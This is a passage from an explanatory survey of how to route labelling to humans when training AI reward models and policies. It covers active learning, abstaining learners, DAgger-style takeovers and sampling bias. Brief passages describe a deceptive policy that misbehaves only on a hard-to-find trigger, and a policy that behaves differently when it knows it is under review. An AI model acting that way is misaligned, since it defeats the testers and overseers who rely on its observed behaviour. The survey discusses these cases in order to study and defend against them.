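2. They train a reward model on each mixture and record its score on RewardBench.
3. They fit a quadratic formula that predicts this score from how many pairs of each kind went to people, such as pairs with long questions or very similar answers.
4. They use the formula to score many more mixtures without training on them, and pick the best.

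On the researchers' own dataset, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat using human labels for every pair. Across the tests on RewardBench, the mixtures did 7–13% better than all-human or all-machine labels. On other benchmarks, where a reward model picked the best of several answers, the advantage was 2–3%. The formula is meant to raise RewardBench scores, so the 2–3% figure is probably a better guide to what other developers could expect.

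Human labels helped most on questions that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple questions don't need a person, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for machines.

### Uncertainty, disagreement or benefit

These systems use three different signals. AERO and the R1 system use uncertainty. RLTHF uses one model's disagreement with another to predict where a person would disagree too. HyPER uses the predicted benefit of a human label. A made-up example shows how these signals can select different cases. It assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently.

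| Question | Person right | Machine right | Chance the machine is wrong | Chance they disagree | Accuracy gained by asking the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98% | 98% | 2% | 4% | 0 points |
| Moderate | 90% | 75% | 25% | 30% | 15 points |
| Very hard | 60% | 60% | 40% | 48% | 0 points |

Uncertainty and predicted disagreement are both highest for the very hard question, where the person is no more accurate than the machine. Of the three measures, only the predicted benefit is highest for the moderate question.

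A more accurate label may still make no difference to the final decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model scored ten aspects of each paper, such as clarity and originality. A rule chose a few aspects on which to consult a person, and a statistical model combined all the scores to predict the paper's average rating from reviewers. Under a linear model, the value of consulting a person about one aspect is

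β² × (the variance in people's judgements that the machine's scores don't explain)

where β is how strongly the unexplained part affects the final rating. Predicted disagreement leaves out β, so it can direct people to aspects that hardly affect the result. It also counts differences that need no human help. If the machine always scores clarity two points too high, it disagrees with people on every paper, but subtracting two points fixes the problem.

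Such biases can be large. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a verdict on each paper, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. Its direct ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were wrong by 1.87 points on average. A statistical model fitted to its scores for the ten aspects reduced the error to about 0.70 points, with no human input on the paper being rated.

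Adding human judgements on three aspects chosen by the formula lowered the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. With two aspects, choosing by predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing by the formula. Choosing by β alone was often worse than choosing at random, so both parts of the formula matter.

The study gives little support for routing case by case, because the formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list did equally well. The human judgements also came from a language model's reading of old reviews, the same reviews that supplied the ratings the system had to predict. Tan and colleagues therefore expect larger errors in real use.

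The formula never chose ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews discussed it and the human judgements on it barely varied. A formula based on variance will miss any concern that is serious but rare. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects. Doing so took one extra question per paper and changed the error by less than 0.01. The medical assistant's developers could likewise send every question about certain dangerous drugs to a pharmacist, regardless of the routing signal.

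### Which person to ask

After routing a case to people, developers must decide who should label it. They can use the reliability version of the Bradley-Terry formula to compare a crowd worker at $1 per label (reliability 0.5) with a pharmacist at $10 (reliability 2). The information in a label runs from 0 bits for a guess to 1 bit for a label that is certainly right.

| Pair | Crowd worker | Pharmacist |
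|---|---|---|
| Close (score gap 1) | 62% right, 0.04 bits | 88% right, 0.47 bits |
| Clear (score gap 4) | 88% right, 0.47 bits | over 99.9% right, 1.00 bits |

On the close pair, the pharmacist provides about 11 times as much information as the crowd worker for 10 times the price, so the two are roughly equal value. On the clear pair, the crowd worker provides nearly five times as much information per dollar. Developers can rank combinations of pair and labeller by expected information per dollar. A fuller calculation would also allow for experts who are too busy or decline to answer.

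Developers seldom know each person's reliability in advance. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it during training by comparing each person's answers with everyone else's and with the rewards the policy receives. In the formula they build on, a trainer's approval multiplies the odds that an action is correct by C/(1 − C), where C is the probability that the trainer is right. Approval from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while approval from someone who is right 30% of the time lowers them, multiplying them by 0.43.

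In a simplified Pac-Man game, policies that assumed a reliability of 80% did badly when the true reliability was lower, while policies that estimated the reliability did well throughout. When the true reliability was 80%, the policies that assumed this figure did better than those that estimated it.

Erskine and colleagues also tested which actions to ask about, using four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control blood glucose in three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Feedback on the most uncertain actions kept glucose in the healthy range 54%, 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50%, 70% and 80% for feedback on random actions. In a taxi game with many good routes, the two kinds of feedback did equally well. The method weights the trainers' answers but doesn't choose which trainer to ask.

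Reliability alone isn't enough for that choice, since a second expert may only repeat the first. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) measures a machine judge's value by how much adding it reduces the existing panel's squared error. By this measure, some judges are copies that add nothing, some improve the panel on most cases, and some are specialists that help only on certain kinds of case. The method adds judges one at a time, sends specialists only the kind of case they help with, and stops when no remaining judge would help enough. It needs a small set of cases with trusted labels to estimate each judge's value.

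On LLMBar, a test that includes deliberately misleading answers, this approach was right 73.3% of the time and used an average of 3.5 judges per case. The best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and a simple combination of all seven judges was right 66.9% of the time. A more careful way of combining all seven had a slightly lower squared error but used twice as many calls. On a set of everyday chatbot comparisons, the approach stopped after one judge.

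The same reasoning could apply to people, though Zhu and colleagues tested only machines. A second general pharmacist might add little on the ibuprofen pair, while a kidney specialist could add a lot if the user has kidney disease. The routing rule has to identify such cases from information available before labelling, such as a mention of kidney disease in the conversation.

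## Finding the mistakes a model makes with confidence

A rule that selects uncertain cases skips confident mistakes, which are errors on cases where the model reports low uncertainty. To catch them, either the model has to get better at detecting what it hasn't learnt, or a person has to find the errors without the model flagging them.

### Cases that the training data leave open

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted systems that detect when the training data don't settle a case and then ask a person, but only when necessary. They retell an old parable about a US army neural network that told Soviet tanks from American ones with remarkable accuracy. The network had learnt to measure brightness, because all the photos of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the photos of American tanks from cloudy ones.

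A rule about tanks and a rule about the weather fitted those photos equally well. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would request a label the first time it was given a photo of an American tank in sunshine. The assistant's reward model could face the same ambiguity. If the safer answer was also the longer one in every labelled pair, we can't tell from the labels whether people prefer safer answers or longer ones.

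If every member of a committee has learnt to classify by brightness, the committee won't flag the photo of an American tank on a sunny day. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model which tracks uncertainty over its parameters would be uncertain in the right places if one of them represented how much the light matters. They say that ensuring the model has the right parameters is quite difficult in practice.

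### Answer correctly or say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had already given a precise version of this goal in *Knows What It Knows*. In their framework, cases arrive one at a time, in any order. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know". If it replies "I don't know", it then sees the answer, possibly with noise. The chance of even one wrong answer in the whole run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must be limited.

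A guarantee that holds for cases in any order matters in reinforcement learning, because the policy's behaviour affects which cases come up next. A guarantee that depends on random draws from a fixed pool stops applying once the policy changes.

In one example, a bar has ten regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible combinations of instigator and peacemaker. As in disagreement-based active learning, the learner keeps every combination that fits what has happened so far. It replies "I don't know" only when those combinations lead to different predictions for tonight's crowd.

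Suppose only Ann and Ben come on the first night. A fight would fit 16 of the 90 combinations and a quiet night the other 74, so the learner replies "I don't know". A fight breaks out, leaving those 16. The next night Ann comes alone, and the learner again replies "I don't know", because eight of the remaining combinations have Ann as the instigator and eight have Ben. Another fight leaves only the eight with Ann. The learner can now predict a quiet night whenever Ann stays away, even though it hasn't identified the peacemaker.

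Every "I don't know" rules out at least one combination, so the learner can say it at most 89 times. In general, the limit is the number of candidate rules minus one. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible crowd might need to say it 1,024 times.

The limit is much higher than for a learner that chooses its own questions. For the drug with 1,000 doses and an unknown safe cut-off, repeated halving finds the cut-off in ten questions. But if the doses arrive in increasing order and all are safe, each answer rules out only one of the 1,001 possible cut-offs, and the learner replies "I don't know" 1,000 times.

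Li and colleagues also show how a learner without this caution can get stuck. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a road network. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It takes the shortest route, observes a cost of 13, and fits weights that match. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent never tries them, even though one has a true cost of 12. A learner that meets their definition can detect that its data don't determine that route's cost, so the agent tries it. With three features, such an agent takes a suboptimal route at most three times.

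### The price of never being wrong

Rare dangers are the hardest cases for this framework. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) discusses problems in which exactly one case is positive. Suppose one of 1,048,576 drug combinations is dangerous. A learner that guesses "safe" until it is proved wrong makes one mistake, but a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes could have to answer "I don't know" 1,048,575 times.

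Allowing a few mistakes reduces this number enormously. With N candidate rules and k permitted mistakes, Balsubramani gives the limit on "I don't know" replies as

(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

For about a million rules, this is 2,048 "I don't know" replies with one permitted mistake and 128 with three. The learner follows the majority of the remaining rules when few rules give a different answer, and replies "I don't know" when many do. With one permitted mistake, "few" means 1,024 or fewer. If the majority is wrong, only those few rules remain, so the one mistake removes nearly all the rules.

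However, this algorithm is given the true answer to every case, including the ones it answered without asking. An assistant that confidently recommends a dangerous combination is corrected only if somebody spots the error. The large reduction in questions therefore depends on someone else checking the answers.

The guarantee of never being wrong also requires one of the candidate rules to be right. If the candidates include several rules about brightness but none about tanks, the surviving rules can all give the same wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues describe an extension that handles some cases where no candidate is right, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple weighted sums. They also report that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of rules, not for neural networks.

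Noise further increases the number of replies needed. The method Li and colleagues describe would use 738 "I don't know" replies on a single pair of answers to estimate the share of people who prefer one of them, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points. Without noise, one such reply is enough.

*KnowRL* (2025) pursues a looser version of the goal with language models. Starting from a few verified examples, the model generates tasks that it confidently classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, and training rewards it for classifying them consistently. This needs very little outside labelling, but a model can be consistently wrong, for example by always classing the same impossible task as feasible.

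### Cheap judges that ask for guidance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, describes a similar requirement for machine judges. Judges that are cheap to run would check far more of a policy's behaviour than people could. Because they will often be weaker than the policy, they need to flag uncertain cases for further guidance. Their uncertainty should therefore be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available.

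Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are poor at reporting their own uncertainty. They also expect that a capable policy may recognise that it is under review and behave differently. Most uncertainty methods ignore this difficulty because they tend to assume that the cases don't react to the judge.

They suggest active learning as one way to find inputs on which a policy fails, but warn that standard algorithms "often fail when searching for adversarial failure cases". They cite Gleave and Irving's study of summaries, in which three selection rules did no better than random choice. This evidence is fairly indirect, because the study used ordinary machine-written summaries rather than inputs designed to fool the model. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Irving called the study "a partial negative result" and expected researchers to solve the problem eventually.

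In the same interview, Irving gave figures for GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations. On one set of questions, people judged 67% of its answers plausible and supported. When it used its reward model's scores to decline a third of the questions, this rose to 80% of the answers it gave. Out of 300 questions, it would decline about 59 of the 99 it would have answered badly, along with 41 it would have answered well. It would still give about 40 bad answers. Irving said that some answers can be plausible, supported and false, and neither the reward model nor the raters were checking for that.

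### How small errors compound

Comparing a model's requests for help with human interventions is easier in robotics, because a person watching a robot can often see a mistake as it happens. Most of this work uses imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions instead of maximising a reward.

A policy that copies a good driver can fail in a way its training error doesn't measure. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few examples of what to do at the edge. When the policy drifts a little toward the edge, it steers badly there and drifts further.

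Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure how bad this can get. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, and one error can cause errors at every later step. An error at the first step can then cost T mistakes, an error at the second step T − 1, and so on, so the expected total grows with the square of T. Their upper limit on the extra mistakes is

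T²ε

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this is 10 mistakes. If errors didn't compound, the expected number would be 0.1.

One remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations and let it act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action she would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy, and repeat. Collecting fresh preference labels on a language model's current answers follows the same reasoning.

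With enough rounds and data, the limit for the best policy found this way becomes

uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of three mistakes, the main term in the example is 0.3. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

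DAgger doesn't rely on the policy's uncertainty to find mistakes, because the expert labels every situation. But this takes a lot of labour, and the labels may be poor. For example, an expert who labels by turning a disconnected steering wheel while the policy drives can't feel the effect of her steering. Later methods therefore give the expert real control, but only some of the time.

### Takeovers that the model triggers

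*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those moments go into the new training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and led to more laps without a crash. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the track, so the experiment didn't test how frequent interruptions affect a person.

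A fixed limit on how far a policy's steering may differ from the expert's is too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore add a second condition. Their policy is a committee of networks, and it may act only if its average action is close to the expert's and its members' actions are close to one another. They found that a policy can match the expert by chance in an unfamiliar situation, so a small difference doesn't show that it has learnt what to do there. In their tests on simulated control tasks, limiting committee disagreement alone worked better than limiting the difference from the expert alone.

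Neither condition is designed to catch a familiar situation in which the policy is likely to fail. A robot may have seen many examples of lowering a ring onto a peg, so that its committee agrees, but still jam the ring against the side. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls the likelihood of failure risk, distinguishes it from novelty, and trains another network to estimate it from whether attempts reach the goal. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is high.

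The person sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system chooses its thresholds so that about 1% of past situations would have exceeded each one. This makes the workload predictable, but the thresholds then depend on how much time the person has rather than how dangerous the task is.

Estimating risk catches some confident mistakes that committee disagreement misses. But it requires a clear signal of success, such as the ring being on the peg, and the assistant's conversations rarely have one. A trained network produces the estimates, and they can also be wrong. Hoque and colleagues trust them only in situations close to those the network was trained on.

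### Takeovers that the person triggers

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watches the policy drive, takes over when the car seems to be heading for trouble, and hands control back once it is safe. Only her actions during these recoveries become new training data. She doesn't need the policy to report uncertainty, and she can use information that its sensors don't provide.

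A person's takeovers can calibrate a policy's warnings. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the policy's committee of networks disagreed each time the person stepped in, and averaged the last quarter of these readings to set a warning threshold. In simulated driving, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as from those below it. It still had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold, though the rate in ordinary driving would probably be lower because these tests started close to parked cars.

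On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions. They also say HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which people can't recognise danger and react to it quickly.

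### Watching or waiting for a call

Hoque and colleagues compared both kinds of trigger on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. All the policies started from the same 30 demonstrations. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The figures for takeovers and human actions are averages per successful attempt during training.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
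|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the person | 3.9 | 20 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted difference from the person | 1.5 | 13 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Committee disagreement | 1.0 | 8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Predicted failure | 0.8 | 35 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Either of these | 0.9 | 44 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
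| HG-DAgger | The person's judgement | 1.5 | 20 | 57/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced a better policy than HG-DAgger, which lets a person step in at any time. But it also kept the person in control for longer. In successful attempts, the person supplied 42% of the actions, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger, so the policy had more corrections to learn from. The extra corrections can't be the whole explanation, because the version of ThriftyDAgger that used only risk also collected many corrections and did no better than the version that used only novelty.

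The last column is more relevant to confident mistakes. It shows how often the trained robots succeeded when a person was available to help. LazyDAgger failed in nine of 20 attempts and the risk-only version in eight. With both methods, the person could act only when the robot requested help, so the requests probably came too late or too rarely, or the robot took back control too soon. With HG-DAgger, the person could step in whenever she saw a problem, and the robot succeeded every time.

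That person watched only one robot. In a second study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three continuously, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help, and the robots completed 9.2. With SafeDAgger, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks and interrupted people about 22 times per session, compared with eight for ThriftyDAgger. People also found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two methods.

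Constant watching works well when one person can give one machine full attention, but it gets worse as the number of machines grows. A good automatic trigger can then do better than constant watching, though a bad one can do worse than no trigger. On a real surgical robot threading a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, which is too small a difference to favour either.

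An AI medical assistant is harder to supervise than these robots because its wrong answers don't look wrong to most people. A supervisor can see a ring jam against a peg, but a patient who reads that ibuprofen is safe to take with her tablets has no reason to object. The supervisor therefore has to be a pharmacist who reads the answers closely.

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 500 as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. The other 40 are confident mistakes, spread among the 9,500 unflagged answers. A pharmacist who reads 500 of those at random will find about two mistakes. From that sample, she could estimate the total number of confident mistakes only very roughly, at anywhere from about five to 140. Reading all 9,500 would take 19 times as long, and she would still miss some. But if 30 of the 40 mistakes concern one family of drugs, which accounts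 for 300 of the unflagged answers, and she suspects that family, she could find most of the mistakes by reading just those 300.

### People who look for failures

People can also act on such suspicions before a failure occurs by creating inputs intended to fool the model, a form of adversarial data collection. Its main advantage over active learning is that a person isn't limited to the model's candidate rules. Anyone who knows what a tank is can photograph an American one in sunshine, and that labelled photo rules out brightness as the distinguishing feature, even if every model in a committee relied on it.

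To find the reward model's confident mistakes, a pharmacist could write a short, safe answer and a long, dangerous one. If the model is 98% sure that the long answer is better, her label favoring the short one pushes the scores about 50 times as hard as a label that agreed with the model. Each pair the model gets wrong this way therefore reveals a confident mistake and provides a strong correction.

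Training a reward model on examples chosen to fool it can make it worse on ordinary inputs. Suppose a reward model can judge answers only by length, and the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 ordinary pairs. The model learns to prefer long answers and is right 60% of the time. The developers then add 400 trick pairs in which the shorter answer is always better. Short answers now win 800 of the 1,400 pairs, so the model learns to prefer them. It gets all the trick pairs right, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs falls to 40%. A model that could recognise the better answer directly wouldn't have to lose accuracy on ordinary pairs to get the trick pairs right. Testing on both kinds of pair would show the developers whether their model has this problem.

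The search for failures can also go on indefinitely. Shah and colleagues describe searches by people and by programs, and say it isn't clear that training on the failures found ever produces a robust policy, rather than just fixing whichever weakness was easiest to find. Opponents can also adapt, as Taylor and colleagues point out: spammers rewrite their messages in response to spam filters, which invalidates any guarantee that assumes new cases will resemble old ones.

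Some failures may be impossible to trigger by writing inputs. Shah and colleagues consider a deceptive policy that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The policy can multiply the factors to check them, but testers can't find them to include in an input. One proposed response is to search over the model's internal activations instead, to recreate the state that seeing the factors would produce. The search needs limits, because it might otherwise create a state in which the model believes that its developers want the bad behaviour.

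A policy that stops failing on the testers' questions may have become safer, or it may have learnt to fail in ways they can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing a policy with different methods from those used to train it. The assistant's developers could train on trick questions from one group of pharmacists, then run the final test with trick questions from a second group who look for failures in a different way.

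## How selection skews the data and gathers labelling errors

Selecting hard cases for labelling raises their share of the training data. Suppose 10% of the questions in the developers' pool are hard ones about drug interactions, and a selection rule makes them 50% of the labelled sample. If the assistant gets 40% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones wrong, its error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% on the pool but 25% on the labelled sample. Hard questions also have five times as much influence on a reward model trained on this sample as they would if the sample were drawn at random from the pool.

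People also make more mistakes on hard cases, so a rule that selects those cases collects more wrong labels. Skewed data and labelling errors both appear within a single round of labelling, and fixing one may not help with the other.

### Weights that undo the skew

Developers can correct the mix by weighting the labels. Hard questions make up half of the sample but should have a tenth of the total weight, so each needs a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each easy question needs a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted error rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10% = 13%, the same as on the pool.

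*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) builds this correction into the selection of cases that arrive one at a time.

1. For each new case, the algorithm sets a probability p of buying its label.
2. It buys the label with that probability and otherwise moves on.
3. If it buys the label, the case gets a weight of 1/p.
4. The learner picks the rule with the smallest weighted loss so far.

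A case with loss L contributes L/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is L. The weighted total is therefore correct on average, however unevenly the algorithm requests labels. In the main version, p is the largest difference in loss that any two rules still under consideration could have on the case. If those rules all make the same prediction, the algorithm requests no label, as in disagreement-based active learning.

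Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the learner ends up with the best available rule even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Some earlier active learning methods can end up with a worse rule no matter how many labels they collect.

However, *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) counts the weights as an extra source of variance. In the example above, estimating the 13% error rate from 100 labels split evenly between hard and easy questions gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 100 random labels. The error is larger because the easy questions carry 90% of the weight but get only half of the labels.

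Selection can also make the estimate more precise if it concentrates on the cases that matter most to the total. If the assistant got 50% of the hard questions wrong but 1% of the easy ones, the same even split would give a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 if the questions to label were chosen at random. The main danger is a very small selection probability, p. If the algorithm picks a case that had a 1% chance of selection, that case counts as 100 cases, and any mistake in its label is also counted 100 times.

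### Giving every case a chance

Developers of language models usually choose from a fixed pool and take each case at most once, so the probabilities change with every choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for this situation. The weight of the mth label is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability with which the method chose that case at that step. With purely random choice, every weight is 1. If the pool has 1,000 cases, the budget is 100 labels and the first choice is equally likely to be hard or easy, the weights for that choice are 0.28 and 1.72. They are less extreme than 0.2 and 1.8 because the labelled cases already make up a tenth of the pool and can stand for themselves.

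The formula works only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection. Most selection rules take the top-ranked case, and no weight can make up for cases that a rule never picks. One remedy is for developers to draw a case at random from the whole pool with probability ε and otherwise take the rule's choice.

Estimates that use a random share can be unbiased but still imprecise. With the same pool and ε = 10%, the weights start at about 0.1 for a case the rule picked and 9.1 for any other. Around ten random labels then carry more than 90% of the total weight, so the estimate is little better than one from those ten labels alone. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest drawing every case at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the rule's score. This avoids such extreme weights while still favouring useful cases.

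Even perfect weights only make the sample match the pool it was drawn from. If the developers collected their questions from medical students but patients will use the assistant, the weighted sample will represent the students' questions.

### Correcting the skew can make training worse

Weighting cases to correct for selection bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped with linear regression. A straight line can't pass through every point, so the mix of cases determines which ones it fits well. But the correction slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits.

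They attribute this to two errors with opposite signs. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new cases. Selected cases are harder than typical ones, which pushes the training loss up. The two errors partly cancel out, and the weights remove only the second.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on a type of network that overfits very little. If it were right, the weights should have helped, because there was little overfitting for them to expose, but they didn't. Murray and colleagues propose an explanation based on the usual trade-off between bias and variance. The evidence that weights can fail to help neural networks is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they fail.

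The effect of a skewed sample also depends on whether the model can represent the true pattern. In the examples in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), a skewed sample did no harm when the model could represent the pattern, but led to much worse predictions when it couldn't. The reward model that got worse on ordinary pairs after training on trick ones couldn't represent the pattern, because it could judge answers only by length. Large language models are far more flexible, so weighting the data may matter little in training them, but these experiments used much smaller models.

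### Why test sets still need random draws

Overfitting can't offset the skew in a test set, because the model hasn't trained on the test cases. In the first example, a test set chosen the same way as the training sample would put the assistant's error rate at 25% instead of 13%.

A skewed test set can also rank models wrongly. Suppose a second assistant is also wrong on 13% of the pool, but its errors are unrelated to the first assistant's uncertainty. On questions selected because the first assistant was uncertain, the first gets 25% wrong and the second still gets 13% wrong, although they are equally accurate on the full pool.

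Developers should therefore draw test cases at random. To include more hard cases, they can draw with known, unequal probabilities and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. Farquhar and colleagues found little downside to using their correction for testing, unlike for training.

### Wrong labels gather on hard cases

Suppose people mislabel 5% of the 900 easy cases in a pool and 30% of the 100 hard ones. The number of errors among 100 labels then depends heavily on which cases the developers choose.

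| Cases labelled | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 7.5 |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 17.5 |
| 80 hard, 20 at random | 25.5 |
| 100 hard | 30 |

A random sample of 100 cases contains about 90 easy cases with 4.5 labelling errors and 10 hard ones with 3. A sample of 100 hard cases contains 30 errors, and replacing a fifth of it with random cases removes only 4.5 of them. Including random cases therefore helps correct skew but does little to reduce noise. If the sample is split evenly between easy and hard cases, weighting hard labels by 0.2 and easy ones by 1.8 would bring the error rate back down to 7.5%, but only by reducing the influence of the hard labels that the developers deliberately sought.

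Along with the 30 errors, the developers get 70 correct labels on hard cases, compared with seven from the random sample. Whether the extra correct labels outweigh the errors depends on how much the errors impair training.

Audits of test questions suggest that a 30% error rate is realistic for some hard material. Most of these audits examined answer keys or grading programs, which serve the same purpose as labels here. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, cites a 2025 audit that found about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

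Selecting the questions that models fail can raise the error rate further. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a solution passes. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was invalid. The flawed problems in OpenAI's sample alone would make up 16% of the set, so part of the difference comes from different standards.

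An answer key is often right even when many models disagree with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A model with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of these questions and confirmed an error in the key for only 23.8%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of 15 older tests on which models scored nearly full marks, and found that label errors didn't account for all of the models' remaining failures.

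Estimates for preference data vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 47.8% in another. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, whereas RLTHF flipped 25% of that dataset's labels to match a reward model. Neither figure is a count of confirmed mistakes.

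### Cases that models can't learn

A selection rule can also waste correct labels. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. It stayed low throughout for 25–30% of examples. They read 100 of these from each of two datasets, and all 200 fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture, some needed outside knowledge, and some were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Wrong labels were too rare to explain so many failures.

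The active learning methods chose these examples early and moved on to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. Labelling them didn't reduce the model's uncertainty about them, so the methods kept choosing more like them. Committee-style methods had the same problem. Methods that look for variety did too, because these examples really were different from the rest.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but developers couldn't use this method directly, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. Whether an example is an outlier also depends on the model. Questions about text in pictures may be very useful to a model that can already read.

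Gao, Li and colleagues found something similar in preference data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), they trained six models on random halves of a dataset and used each one to measure the DPO loss on the half it hadn't seen. They then ranked the pairs by average loss and trained a new policy on the easiest half. This raised win rates on a standard chatbot test by 9–16% compared with training on the full dataset.

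They argue that the hardest pairs were mostly too difficult for the models, not mislabelled, because flipping the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help and larger models benefited from more of the data (81% for a model with 14 billion weights, against 64% for one with 3 billion). But the flipping test rules out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. Hard pairs also did more damage in the dataset known to contain mislabelled examples.

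When Gao and colleagues trained a policy on easy pairs first and hard pairs later, mixing random examples into every batch didn't help. Random examples can keep familiar cases in the data, but the policy still trains on the pairs it can't learn.

### One label on many cases or several on a few

The simplest way to reduce labelling errors is to have more people label each case. If each person is wrong on 30% of hard cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three people is wrong on 21.6% and a majority vote of five on 16.3%. But each repeat label could have gone to a new case instead. With 300 labels for hard cases, the options are as follows.

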